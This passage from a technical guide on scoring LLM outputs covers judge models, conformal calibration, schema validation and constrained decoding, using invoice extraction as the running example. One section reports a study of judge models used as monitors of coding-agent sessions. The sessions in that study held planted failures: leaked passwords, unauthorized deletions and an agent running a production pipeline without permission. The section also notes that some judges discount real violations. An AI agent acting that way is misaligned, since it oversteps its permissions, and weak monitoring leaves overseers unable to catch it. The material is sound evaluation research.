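The extra detail in a weighted mean helps only if it is related to quality. Sheng and colleagues compared printed grades and weighted means with human ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, using three judges and four criteria. Spearman's rank correlation with the human ratings was higher for the weighted mean in 11 of the 12 combinations. With GPT-4o mini judging coherence, for example, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was lower for the weighted mean in 8 of the 12, but the common version of τ adjusts for ties,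 which may favor the printed grades. The evidence therefore supports at most a modest gain from using the weighted mean.

The weighted mean may lose its advantage when the judge reasons at length before grading. The grade's probabilities are conditional on what the model has already written, as with the extractor's hidden reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "this deserves a 4", the probability of a 4 is close to 1 and the weighted mean is close to 4.

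### What a judge can check

A judge can compare the record with the source document. If an extractor always takes the net amount as the total, token log-probabilities miss the error, but a judge given the page may detect it because the tax line is below the recorded amount. In the earlier example, such errors raised the abstention rate from 15% to 28%, so a judge that detected most of them could save the clerk a lot of work.

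The judge can also apply the company's instructions. If these define the total as the amount due after discounts, the judge can check the record against that definition. Its own knowledge may also help it catch an invoice date 40 years in the future or a misspelling of a well-known vendor's name. And it can treat "3 March 2026" and "2026-03-03" as the same date, whereas the extractor splits its probability between them.

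The judge needs only the text of the record, so it works with any extractor, including one that returns no log-probabilities. The company can also ask it to rate each field, or how serious an error is.

A judge model's rating doesn't help when the evidence is missing. If a smudge makes a 3 look like an 8, the judge sees the same smudge. The remaining errors may also become harder to spot as extractors improve. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

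### Harsh and lenient judges

Judge models use the same rating scale differently. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models that rated 2,904 sessions in which an AI agent wrote code. The researchers had inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorized deletions, and each judge used a written rubric to rate severity from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high ratings and the Claude models lower ones.

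If a judge model is consistently harsh, the order of the scores doesn't change, so calibration corrects for the harshness. The company has to recalibrate if it changes judges. Harshness that varies from case to case reorders the scores.

In one of Apollo Research's examples, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline without permission, and the reference severity was 8. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design, and the reference severity was 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated both cases 2, and GPT-5.5 rated both 7. The first judge was lenient and the second harsh, but no threshold on either one's ratings could separate the serious case from the trivial one. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated them 6 and 1, so any threshold between those ratings would separate them.

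Across all the sessions, the ranking was much better than these examples suggest. The best single judge for ranking, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings. Several language models produced the reference ratings using information about the inserted failures, and the researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 ratings they checked by hand. The correlation therefore measures agreement with a more elaborate set of judges, and the true accuracy could be lower.

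### Shared gaps and self-preference

A judge that is the same model as the extractor, or a close relative, may have the same gaps in knowledge. If both wrongly take "total" to mean the net amount, the judge gives the incorrect record a top rating.

Apollo Research subtracted each judge's rating from the reference rating and correlated these errors between judges. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. The related Claude and GPT judges therefore made similar mistakes. This is indirect evidence that a judge may overlook the mistakes of a related generator, because the same similarities could cause both problems, but the correlations don't measure how often that happens.

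The usual remedy is a judge from another provider, or an average over several judges. Averaging helps less when the judges' errors are correlated. For two judges with equally large errors, it reduces the spread of the errors by about 6% if the correlation is 0.78, and by 29% if the errors are uncorrelated. Apollo Research found that averaging different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, and all of its best combinations mixed providers. But the gains over the best single judge were small. Averaging GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 raised the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.91, and the best trio reached 0.92. These gains may be overstated, because Apollo chose and tested the combinations on the same sessions. The reference ratings also came from several models, which may favor averages over several models.

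Judges may also give higher ratings to text they wrote. Jung and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng for this finding, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) lists it among the known biases of judges without measuring it. This self-preference is a serious problem for anyone who uses a judge to compare models from different companies. It matters less for a threshold on one extractor, because every record comes from the same model. If the judge adds one point to each record's rating, the order stays the same.

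The scale stops at 5, though, so a judge that adds a point to records that deserve a 4 or a 5 gives both a 5 and hides the difference between them. The bonus could also be larger for wrong records, for example if the judge rates as plausible the kind of mistake it makes itself. Using a different model as the judge avoids most of these problems. The company can also test for them by comparing the two judges' abstention rates on labeled records.

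### Length, style and order

A judge may favor longer answers, a certain style, or the first of two answers. Gupta and Kumar cite studies from 2023 for the effects of length and order. A fixed JSON format removes most differences in length and style between invoice records. Order matters only when the judge compares two outputs, and the engineer can then run the comparison twice, swapping the order of the outputs, and average the results.

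The context of an output can also affect the rating. Apollo Research noticed that Claude models often correctly identified a violation but then discounted it heavily when the session looked like local or internal development work. A more precise rubric or a judge from another provider may help.

A judge's comparisons can also form cycles, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and averaging over the two orders may not remove them. Gupta and Kumar looked for cycles by having four models compare eight systems' summaries of each of 30 articles. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries were cycles, but depending on the judge and the criterion, between a third and two-thirds of the articles had at least one. For one article, 30% of the groups judged by Mistral Small were cycles, more than the 25% that coin flips would produce. No ranking of those summaries can agree with all the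 judge's preferences. Absolute ratings can't form cycles, which is one reason to prefer them for a threshold.

The wording of the judge's prompt seems to matter little on average. Sheng and colleagues rephrased their prompt five ways for GPT-4o mini and used its ratings to predict human ratings of coherence. Across the rephrasings, the prediction intervals averaged between 2.97 and 3.03 points wide. Individual ratings may still have changed, so the engineer should settle on the wording before calibration, as the proof requires anyway.

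### Bunched and unstable ratings

Judges often give most outputs a high grade or state high confidence in most of their verdicts. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the majority of human raters on 72% of pairs in one dataset, but its stated confidence was off by more than 20 percentage points on average, mainly because it was too high. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the average error was 41 points. High ratings are harmless if correct outputs still get higher ratings than incorrect ones, but they can't be used to rank outputs that share the top grade. Using the weighted mean or averaging over several judges reduces the number of ties.

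A judge's ratings can also cluster around the wrong value. People gave nearly all the news summaries a high grade for fluency, but GPT-4o mini's grades differed from theirs by almost two points on average. The scale ends at 5, so most of the model's grades must have been too low.

Repeated runs can produce different grades for the same output. In one example from Sheng and colleagues, a judge rated the same summary 5 in one run and 4 in another, but the weighted means were 4.64 and 4.37, only about a quarter of a point apart. Setting the temperature to zero can reduce this variation. With a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the intervals for coherence were 2.66 points wide at temperature 1 and 2.30 at temperature 0. With GPT-4o mini, the temperature made no difference.

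Averaging repeated ratings reduces random variation but leaves any consistent bias. Apollo Research found that repetition helped smaller models most, and that larger and newer models already gave more stable ratings. Even for small models, adding a rating from a different model almost always helped more than running the same model again.

Random variation in the judge's ratings doesn't invalidate the conformal guarantee, provided the company rates calibration records and new records in the same way. Giving a withheld record another chance that the calibration records didn't get would break this condition. Suppose each rating independently has an 80% chance of failing a wrong record. If the clerk's software requests up to three ratings and releases the record as soon as it passes once, the probability of withholding it falls to about 51%.

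### An interval around the rating

Conformal methods can use a judge's rating for two purposes that are easy to confuse. The invoice company uses the rating as the record's nonconformity score and withholds records whose ratings are too poor. Some researchers instead use the rating to predict the grade a person would give, by computing an interval that contains the human grade with, for example, 90% probability. Their nonconformity score is usually the distance between the judge's rating and the human grade, so it measures the judge's error rather than errors in the output.

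If the judge gives a record a 4 and the calibrated distance is 1, the interval runs from 3 to 5. At least 90% of such intervals contain the human grade, but that coverage alone doesn't limit how many bad records the company releases.

If a system releases only outputs whose whole interval lies at 4 or above, an output that a person would grade below 4 can get through only when its interval misses the human grade. Intervals miss the human grade for at most 10% of all outputs, so this rule also limits the joint error rate, the share of all outputs that are released and that a person would grade below 4, to 10%. The rule may withhold many outputs. If the interval extends 1 point on either side of the judge's rating, only outputs that the judge rates 5 would qualify.

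Three studies have computed such intervals or sets for the SummEval news summaries, with a target of 90% coverage. Sheng and colleagues tested nine conformal methods with three judges: GPT-4o mini, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. They calibrated on half of the summaries and tested on the other half, over 30 random splits. They recommend R2CCP for its balance of coverage and width. This method trains a small neural network to predict the distribution of human scores from the log-probabilities of the judge's five possible grades, then keeps the scores whose predicted density is above a calibrated cutoff. Its coverage on SummEval was between 89.4% and 90.9%.

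Gupta and Kumar used the simpler method, which includes every grade within a calibrated distance of the judge's grade. They tested four judges on 240 of the summaries and averaged the results over 20 random splits. Coverage was between 92.8% and 100%, because whole-number grades make it hard to get exactly 90%.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combined the three judges that Sheng and colleagues used. The method averages the endpoints of the three intervals, giving more weight to judges that have agreed with the others in the past, and then adjusts the result on a separate 10% of the data. With R2CCP as the underlying method, coverage was between 89.8% and 90.7%.

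The table shows the average width of the intervals and the average number of grades in the sets. Where it gives a range, that covers the different judges. On a scale from 1 to 5, an interval can be at most 4 points wide and a set can contain at most 5 grades.

| Criterion | R2CCP, one judge (points) | R2CCP, three judges combined (points) | Grades within a fixed distance, one judge (number of grades) |
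|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 0.61–0.69 | 0.66 | 4.48–4.98 |
| Fluency | 0.89–0.95 | 0.92 | 4.76–4.99 |
| Relevance | 1.97–2.00 | 1.98 | 2.82–3.17 |
| Coherence | 2.30–2.62 | 2.44 | 3.04–4.51 |

The two methods rank the criteria in nearly opposite orders. For summaries from the same collection, consistency and fluency have the narrowest intervals with R2CCP and the largest sets with the fixed distance. Gupta and Kumar conclude that judges can't reliably grade these two criteria, but judge bias is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. If a judge gives fluent summaries a 2 or a 3 when people give them a 5, a set centered on the judge's grade has to cover nearly the whole scale to include the 5. R2CCP learns from the calibration data that people usually give high grades, so it can place a narrow interval near the top.

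A judge can have narrow intervals without being good. Human fluency grades vary so little that a narrow interval near 5 would contain most of them even if no judge were used. Fluency's intervals were among the narrowest of the four criteria, but it had the lowest rank correlation between the judges' weighted means and the human ratings. The correlation is more useful than the interval width for setting a threshold on outputs.

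Sheng and colleagues also tested the midpoint of the R2CCP interval as a corrected rating. For GPT-4o mini's coherence ratings, the midpoint reduced the mean squared error from 1.73 to 0.79, but its rank correlation was 0.51, the same as for the weighted mean. It corrected the judge's bias but ranked the outputs about as well as before, so it would hardly change how often the invoice system abstains. With the other two judges, the midpoint improved the rank correlation for coherence by about 0.06.

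They also compared the judges with people by predicting the average of three human grades from one of the three, chosen at random. For coherence, this gave intervals of 2.0 points with 96% coverage, while all three judges had wider intervals and lower coverage in the same split. On the other criteria, the judges were about as precise as a person or more precise. The human rater had an unfair advantage because that person's grade was part of the average.

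### Does a wide interval mean that the judge is wrong?

Sheng and colleagues suggest treating a wide interval as a warning not to trust the rating. Good coverage doesn't establish that this works, because intervals can have the right coverage overall and still be wide for outputs the judge rated accurately. The invoice company would want to know whether the judge's grade is further from the human grade when the interval is wide.

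Pooling all their judges and criteria, Gupta and Kumar found a rank correlation of 0.58 between the size of the set and the size of the judge's error. But most of that correlation comes from differences between the criteria, since fluency and consistency had both the largest sets and large errors. Within one criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. A company that rates every record on the same criterion would get only these weaker correlations.

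With their method, the size of a set depends only on the grade for any one judge, criterion and calibration set, so it adds no information to the grade. For example, with a calibrated distance of 1, a grade of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4} and a grade of 5 gives {4, 5}, because the scale ends there. They found that different judges tended to produce large sets for the same summaries. This could happen simply because the judges gave those summaries middling grades, which weakens their conclusion that the summaries were hard to grade.

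A wide interval is more informative if the method can widen it for reasons other than the grade, as R2CCP can. For example, R2CCP can take into account that Summary A in the earlier table had its probability spread over grades 2, 3 and 4.

### Doubts about the reported coverage

Sheng and colleagues also tested harder material, four sets of about 200 reasoning problems each, and some methods' intervals fell short of their 90% coverage target. R2CCP averaged 84% to 88% coverage, and another method fell as low as 56%. Some methods reached the target, but one of them produced intervals 3.0 to 3.8 points wide, nearly the whole scale. With SocREval, a prompt designed for judging reasoning, rounding the ends of the R2CCP intervals to possible grades raised coverage to between 87% and 92%.

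The researchers suggest that the small datasets led to poor calibration. That can't be the whole explanation, because split conformal prediction reaches its target on average with any number of calibration cases. A shortfall of more than 30 points, averaged over 30 splits, suggests that the procedure broke one of the proof's conditions. For example, it may have used the same cases both to train the prediction model and to set the cutoff.

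There are stronger reasons to doubt the results for combined judges. Liu's last calibration step should guarantee 90% coverage on average, however poor the original intervals are. Yet for one method on one set of reasoning problems, the paper reports 74.0% coverage, close to the 74.1% average of the three single judges. The interval widths in the table above are also nearly the same as the single judges' average. The paper's figures for single judges are identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, although Liu describes using 40% of the data for calibration instead of 50%, which would normally change them slightly. The study therefore doesn't establish that combining intervals from several judges makes them more precise. For coherence, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 alone had narrower intervals than the combination.

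### Judges that abstain

A judge can also withhold its verdict when its confidence is low. Jung and colleagues built a system in which the judge picks the better of two texts only if its confidence is at least λ. They set λ using Learn then Test with an exact binomial bound, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α of the judge's verdicts differ from people's choices.

One method measures a judge's confidence by simulating a group of human raters. The judge answers the same question under five prompts, each containing five examples of one person's past choices. The confidence is the average probability of the winning verdict across the five prompts, so it falls if the simulated raters disagree. With GPT-4 Turbo, this method raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, and from 0.73 to 0.76 on TL;DR, a set of summaries.

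Part of the gain comes from averaging over several prompts. When Jung and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, the AUROC on AlpacaEval was still 0.71. But on TL;DR, random labels removed nearly all of the improvement, so real labels seem to matter for some tasks.

The full system saves money by using cheaper judges first. Mistral-7B gives the verdict if its confidence reaches a set threshold. Otherwise the question goes to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4 Turbo, each with its own threshold, and the system abstains if no model reaches its threshold. The table shows results for conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot answers. The target was 85% agreement with people, with δ = 0.1 and 500 calibration cases. The last column gives the share of 1,000 random splits in which the system met the target.

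| Rule | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, if its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold from the calibration error with no safety margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges in sequence, threshold from the binomial bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking the confidence at face value missed the target almost every time. The sequence of judges met it about as often as the theory requires, and GPT-4 Turbo produced only 17.5% of the sequence's verdicts. With five prompts per judge to simulate raters, the sequence cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every pair. With one prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo and judged 60.9% of the pairs. The extra prompts therefore raised the share of pairs judged by about two percentage points, at more than four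 times the price. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Current ones would need new thresholds and might judge more pairs.

The system tended to abstain on pairs where people also disagreed more. On the pairs it judged, an average of 90% of human raters chose the majority's answer, compared with 82% on the pairs where it abstained. Whether an invoice record is correct is seldom a matter of taste, so a model judging invoices would abstain for other reasons, such as a bad scan.

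The invoice company could use the same sequence. A cheap judge would decide whether each record is correct, a better one would judge the doubtful cases, and the clerk would check the records that neither judge decided or that either judge rejected. Suppose the judges decide on 700 of 1,000 records and agree with the clerk's verdict on 95% of those. At most 35 wrong records can get through, or 3.5% of all invoices, which is within the company's limit. But the guarantee covers acceptances and rejections together. If the judges accept 500 records and all 35 mistakes are among them, 7% of the released records are wrong.

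## What can schema validation tell about an output?

Schema validation checks the record against fixed rules about its form, without using the invoice. The same record always gets the same result, whereas a judge model, which takes the invoice as input, may give a different rating from one run to the next. Validation takes almost no compute, but it can find only the errors that break a rule.

### The checks in order

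*Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025) gives an example similar to the invoice extractor. The source text reports a payment of $1,530.00 to Brightstone Manufacturing for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. The model's record has the right vendor and currency, but gives the date as 2024-02-31 and the total as 1530.50. A validator would check the record as follows.

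1. Parse the text. A missing brace, or a friendly sentence before the opening brace, would end the process here. This record parses.
2. Look for the required fields. All four are present.
3. Compare the types. If the schema asks for text in the date field, "2024-02-31" passes, because it is text. The model put the total in quotation marks, which makes it text as well, so a schema that asks for a number would reject it. Without the quotation marks it passes.
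4. Check the stated constraints, for example that the total is above zero and that the date exists. 31 February fails a real date check.

The wrong total, written as a number, passes all four steps. It is positive and looks like an amount of money, and the schema does not check it against the page.

Even an impossible date such as 2024-02-31 fails validation only if the engineer has asked for the check. JSON Schema, the most common language for writing such rules, has a keyword that marks a text field as a date, but many validators ignore it by default. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) turned format checks on for their tests of structured output in *JSONSchemaBench*. A pattern that requires four digits, two digits and two digits would not catch the error, because 2024-02-31 matches it.

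An invalid record can also contain the right amount. If the model had written the total as "1530.00", with the quotation marks, the amount would have been correct despite the wrong type. The company can convert such values before validation, as long as it does the same to the calibration records.

Current models' outputs rarely violate the schema but often contain mistakes. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting JSON records from written text, text from scanned documents and meeting transcripts. Of GPT-5.4's records, 99.3% met the schema but only 46.9% fully matched the reference, so validation would have caught roughly 1% of the imperfect ones. Of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's records, 93.9% met the schema and 48.4% fully matched, so validation would have caught about 12% of the imperfect ones.

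Some mismatches in that benchmark wouldn't matter to a user. An answer of "United States" counts as wrong if the reference has "American", and so does a list with the right items in the wrong order. The averages also give more weight to complicated schemas. But strict matching doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.4 still got only 87% when Singh and colleagues scored each value separately and gave partial credit for overlapping words.

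### A yes-or-no score

Suppose that 40 of the invoice extractor's 200 wrong records per 1,000 fail validation and 160 pass, and that all 800 correct records pass. The figures that follow are calculated from these assumed proportions. A record scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes.

With only two scores, the company can release everything, for a joint error rate of 20%, release only the 960 valid records, of which 160 are wrong, for a joint error rate of 16%, or withhold everything. Both error rates exceed the 5% limit, so the company abstains on every invoice.

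Breaking ties at random helps a little. The system can then release 31% of the valid records, or 300 records, 50 of them wrong. It abstains on 70% of invoices, compared with 75% for a score unrelated to correctness. The validity score's AUROC is 0.60, because a fifth of the wrong records score above every correct one and the rest tie with the correct ones.

The result depends on how many of the wrong records are invalid. If 160 were invalid and 40 were valid, releasing the valid records would give a joint error rate of 4% and an abstention rate of 16%, close to the 15% needed with a perfect score. A small model without any help in following a schema might come close to this split, but the models in the 2026 benchmark don't.

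### Constrained decoding

Many systems now prevent invalid output instead of detecting it. In constrained decoding, a program called a grammar engine tracks what the model has written. Before each new token, it works out which tokens could continue a valid record and sets the probability of all the others to zero. After the opening brace of an invoice record, for example, the engine might allow only a quotation mark and the beginning of a field name. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and uses them to pick the next token.

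If the engine works perfectly and the model finishes every record, all the records are valid. They all score 0, so the AUROC of schema validity falls to 0.5. This helps the software that reads the records, but the company can no longer use schema failures as a warning sign. The 40 records that used to fail now pass and may still be wrong.

If all 40 are still wrong, abstention with random tie-breaking rises from 70% to 75%. When validity is the only score, the constraint lowers abstention only if it makes at least 34 of the 40 correct. This matters much less with a better score for the valid records.

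It isn't clear how often the constraint corrects a record. Geng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on three reasoning tasks, with the answer in a JSON field. Accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 80.1% without constraints to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine, and the gains on the other two tasks ranged from nothing to about 3 percentage points. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues, which found that requiring a format harms reasoning. Geng and colleagues describe a reply to that paper that attributes the losses to poor prompts and badly designed schemas. None of these tasks involved copying values from a document.

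### What can still fail

Constrained decoding guarantees that the text so far is a valid start to a record, but not that the model will complete the record. If the model reaches its output limit halfway through a long list of line items, the text stops without its closing braces and doesn't parse. A hosted model may also return a refusal instead of a record. These failures are easy to detect, and the company can give such outputs an infinite score so that the system always withholds them.

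The other failures come from the engine. JSON Schema has dozens of features, and most engines support only some of them. Geng and colleagues collected about 10,000 real schemas and measured how many each engine accepted without an error, and for how many of those the model then produced a valid record. The table gives both figures in that order.

| Engine | Function calls | Schemas with 10–30 fields | Schemas with 100–500 fields |
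|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100%, 90% | 100%, 65% | 100%, 13% |
| Guidance | 98%, 98% | 90%, 96% | 60%, 69% |
| XGrammar | 100%, 93% | 91%, 87% | 69%, 41% |
| OpenAI | 89%, 100% | 30%, 97% | 9%, 100% |

OpenAI's engine rejected most of the complicated schemas, but its output nearly always complied with those it accepted. Geng and colleagues attribute this to a cautious choice of supported features. Its figures aren't directly comparable with those of the open-source engines, because those ran with a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The test also penalized slow engines by limiting them to 40 seconds for preparing the schema and 40 for writing the record. The test dates from January 2025, and the engines may support more features now.

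An under-constrained engine allows records that break the schema. Validating its output afterwards is still useful, because some records will fail. In an official test suite, XGrammar allowed invalid records at least once in 38 of the 45 feature categories, while Guidance did so in one.

An over-constrained engine forbids records that the schema allows. If it blocks the correct value, the model has to write a different one, and no validator can find the error because the record is still valid.

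The invoice company's schema has three fields. Geng and colleagues excluded schemas with fewer than 10 fields from their main experiments because those schemas were too easy, so a good engine should almost never fail on the company's schema. Validity would then be nearly constant across outputs.

### How the mask changes log-probabilities

Blocking tokens also changes the probabilities that a token-based score relies on. Let Z_i be the total probability of the tokens that the engine allows at step i. A token that had probability p_i before the mask has

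q_i = p_i / Z_i

after it. Taking negative logarithms and adding them up over the record gives

S_masked = S − R, where R = −(log Z_1 + log Z_2 + … + log Z_L).

S is the summed negative log-probability of the same tokens before masking. R is zero if the engine never blocked tokens the model was likely to generate, and positive otherwise, so masking can only make a record look safer.

Suppose the schema restricts the vendor to a list that contains "Acme Tools" and "Apex", and the invoice comes from Acme Travel, which isn't on the list. For the first token, the model gives "Acme" probability 0.9 and "Apex" 0.1. After "Acme", it gives "Travel" 0.99 and "Tools" 0.01. The engine allows "Acme", because a valid name starts that way, but then blocks "Travel". "Tools" is the only token left, so its probability becomes 1.

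The record contains the name Acme Tools, which has a masked probability of 0.9 and a score of 0.11. Before masking, the model gave that name a probability of 0.009, for a score of 4.71. The record would probably be released under a threshold on the masked probabilities but withheld under a threshold on the original ones.

The mask also changes how often the model gives each valid answer. If the company let the model write freely and kept only names on the list, "Apex" would make up 92% of them and "Acme Tools" 8%. With the mask, "Acme Tools" appears 90% of the time. Masking one token at a time differs from sampling from the model's valid outputs because the engine allows a beginning without accounting for how likely a valid ending is. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues for the finding that simple versions of constrained decoding distort the model's distribution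 in this way and lower the quality of the content.

Forcing output to fit a schema can also produce wrong numbers. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that would write "89,000" where the schema allows only digits. The engine blocks the comma, and the model, now in an unfamiliar context, might write 890000. If another field follows the amount, the engine may allow the comma, because in JSON it ends the number, and the record would then contain a total of 89.

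Masking does not break the conformal guarantee, which holds for any score. The only harm it can do is to make the score rank the records less well. A company that runs an open model can avoid this by saving each token's probability from before the mask. With a hosted model, it would have to find out whether the provider returns probabilities from before the mask, from after it, or not at all.

R could itself be a score, since it is large when the model repeatedly gave high probability to tokens the schema forbids. Neither the experiments by Geng and colleagues nor the comparison of scores by Goh and Mueller tests whether it separates right records from wrong ones. Some of the blocked probability would be harmless, such as that from a model's habit of putting a remark before the record, so it would make sense to sum R only over the tokens inside the field values.

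A more permissive schema reduces the need for such repairs. If the vendor field also allows "other" and the total can be empty, the model can produce valid output without guessing.

### Retrying until the record is valid

If a provider doesn't offer constrained decoding, the company can instead validate the record and ask again if it fails. *Structured outputs*, a page in the vendor Modular's handbook, notes that this works with almost any model, but that each retry takes time and uses tokens, and that the system may run out of attempts before getting a valid record.

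Retries change which records the system scores. Invoices that need a second attempt are probably harder than the rest, and their valid records may be wrong more often. The calibration set has to include these records as the system would release them.

Suppose the company calibrates on valid first attempts only. Of every 1,000 invoices, 960 produce a valid record on the first attempt, and the system releases at most 48 wrong records (5%) from these. In use, the system also retries the 40 invalid records, and all 40 come back valid, but 30 are wrong. If these 30 get low scores, the system releases up to 78 wrong records per 1,000 invoices, a joint error rate of 7.8%.

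The solution is to run the whole procedure on the calibration invoices, with the same prompts and maximum number of attempts, and score the final record. An invoice that never produces a valid record stays in the calibration set with an infinite score. Conformal risk control then works as usual because retries depend only on the validator, so the final record is the same at every threshold. If the threshold triggered retries, the final record could change with it.

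The number of attempts a record took to pass validation may also be informative. A record that passed on the third try could get a higher score than one that passed on the first, which would break some of the ties among valid records.

### Rules beyond the schema

A validator can count violations instead of only reporting whether a record is valid. A record with a missing vendor and an impossible date would score 2, and one with only the impossible date would score 1. The count is of little use to the invoice company because valid records, which contain most of the errors, all still score 0. With constrained decoding, every record scores 0. The count also depends on the schema's design, since one missing block of nested fields may count as one violation or as ten.

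Rules that connect several fields are more promising. JSON Schema can't state that the line items must add up to the total, but a few lines of code can check it. Grammar engines don't enforce such rules, so these checks remain informative under constrained decoding. They can also catch errors to which the model assigns high probability. For example, if an invoice shows a net amount of 1,000 and tax of 200, an extractor that records 1,000 as the total fails the check.

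Suppose a sum check flags 120 of the 160 valid but wrong records, along with 40 of the 800 correct ones because of discounts or misread line items. Including the 40 invalid records, the system withholds 200 of 1,000 and releases 40 errors, which meets the 5% limit with 20% abstention. If the check flags only 100 of the wrong records, 60 errors (6%) get through. With a yes-or-no score, the system then has to withhold everything, or abstain on 32% with random tie-breaking. These detection rates are also invented, but they show that a small change in a rule's quality can greatly change the abstention rate when the score has only two values.

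The size of the discrepancy gives a finer score. A difference of one cent is probably rounding, while a difference equal to the tax suggests a particular mistake. A larger discrepancy does not always mean a worse output, though, because a large unexplained amount may be a shipping charge that the schema has no field for.

Such rules require the extractor to read the line items and the tax as well as the total, and an error in any of these extra fields can cause a correct total to be flagged. A model may also add up the items it has read and record the sum as the total, so that a misread item produces a record that is consistent but wrong. Nobody can check a vendor's name by arithmetic, though the company could look it up in its list of suppliers.

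### Running generated code

For a computer program, the counterpart of schema validation is checking that the program compiles. Running it reveals much more, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* to decide when a model should decline a programming task.

Their measure of difficulty is the probability that k attempts at a task are all wrong. If c of n sampled programs are correct, the estimate is

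H@k = C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C counts the ways of choosing k programs. With 2 correct programs out of 10, H@1 is 0.8 and H@3 is about 0.47. Computing it requires reliable tests, which exist for the calibration tasks but not for new ones. For a new task the system, CodeRefuser, therefore does the following:

1. The model writes several programs and a set of test inputs.
2. The system runs every program on every test.
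3. It discards tests that look faulty.
4. It groups the programs that gave identical results on all remaining tests.
5. It declines the task if no group contains a large enough share of the programs. In another version, it declines if the entropy of the group sizes is too high.

This is sampling agreement measured by behavior instead of wording. Liu and colleagues used the same principle when they grouped database queries by their results. Comparing the text of two programs is unreliable because they can look entirely different and do the same thing.

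Faulty tests are the main difficulty. A test might give a Fibonacci program a negative input, which makes no sense and which the task description doesn't cover. One correct program may stop with an error, another may return 0, and a third may recurse until it crashes. The test then puts three correct programs in three groups, and the system declines a task that the model can do. CodeRefuser removes tests on which many programs crash or the results differ widely. This filter could also discard useful evidence of errors, because a hard but legitimate test on which wrong programs disagree would look much the same.

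Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds with Learn then Test and evaluated the system with open code models on two collections of short Python problems. They report that its precision, the share of declined tasks that really were too hard, was on average 26.5 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. They chose precision over recall because a system can get high recall by declining nearly everything. But a system can also get high precision by declining only a few hopeless tasks, so precision alone doesn't determine how many bad programs the system accepts.

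Their guarantee is also an average, because Learn then Test bounds only the expected failure over all tasks, with a declined task counting as zero. Part of the paper describes the guarantee as if it held for each task the system accepts.

### A comparison on structured outputs

The study closest to the invoice problem, by Goh and Mueller, compares several scores on extracted records. Both work for Cleanlab, which develops and sells one of the methods they tested. They used four datasets and five models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the five models.

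| Dataset | Fields correct | Documents with every field correct |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, dates, amounts and similar items in financial news | 89–95% | 42–70% |
| Personal data in short messages | 97–98% | 26–46% |
| Insurance claims | 75–78% | 30–40% |
| Properties of small data tables | 83–96% | 28–77% |

A model can get most fields right but few documents entirely right. The personal-data records have 56 fields, most of them empty, and GPT-4.1 mini got 96.6% of the fields right but only 26% of the documents. If its errors had been independent, about 14% of the documents would have been right, so the errors must cluster in some documents.

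Schema validation misses many of the errors. In one sentence, GPT-4.1 mini took the pronoun "us" for a location. For an insurance claim that mentioned no insured object, it invented one with the identifier OBJ-000001.

The study compared these scores:

- the average log-probability of the record's tokens;
- a judge's rating of the whole record;
- a judge's ratings of the individual fields, either all in one call or with a separate call for each field;
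- Cleanlab's method, CONSTRUCT, which makes five calls to a judge model with different prompts and combines the answers into scores for the record and for each field.

One of the five prompts has the judge argue that the record is wrong and then give a confidence from 0 to 100. Others have it give a number or a verbal grade for every field, or list the incorrect fields. GPT-4.1 mini judged all the records, including those from stronger models. The study left out log-probabilities for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro because those models didn't return them at the time.

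CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole records on all four datasets and with all five models. Goh and Mueller show the AUROCs in charts and summarize the advantage as 25% greater precision and recall than the alternatives. The single judge was moderately good. Average log-probability varied widely from model to model, which isn't surprising for records with dozens of predictable field names and empty values. A separate judge call per field was better at finding the wrong field than one call for all fields. CONSTRUCT was better than both and needed less computation than the separate calls.

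Dropping any one of the five prompts lowered the overall AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7% of its value, so the gain doesn't depend on a single prompt. Adding a sixth prompt improved the AUROC by less than 1%.

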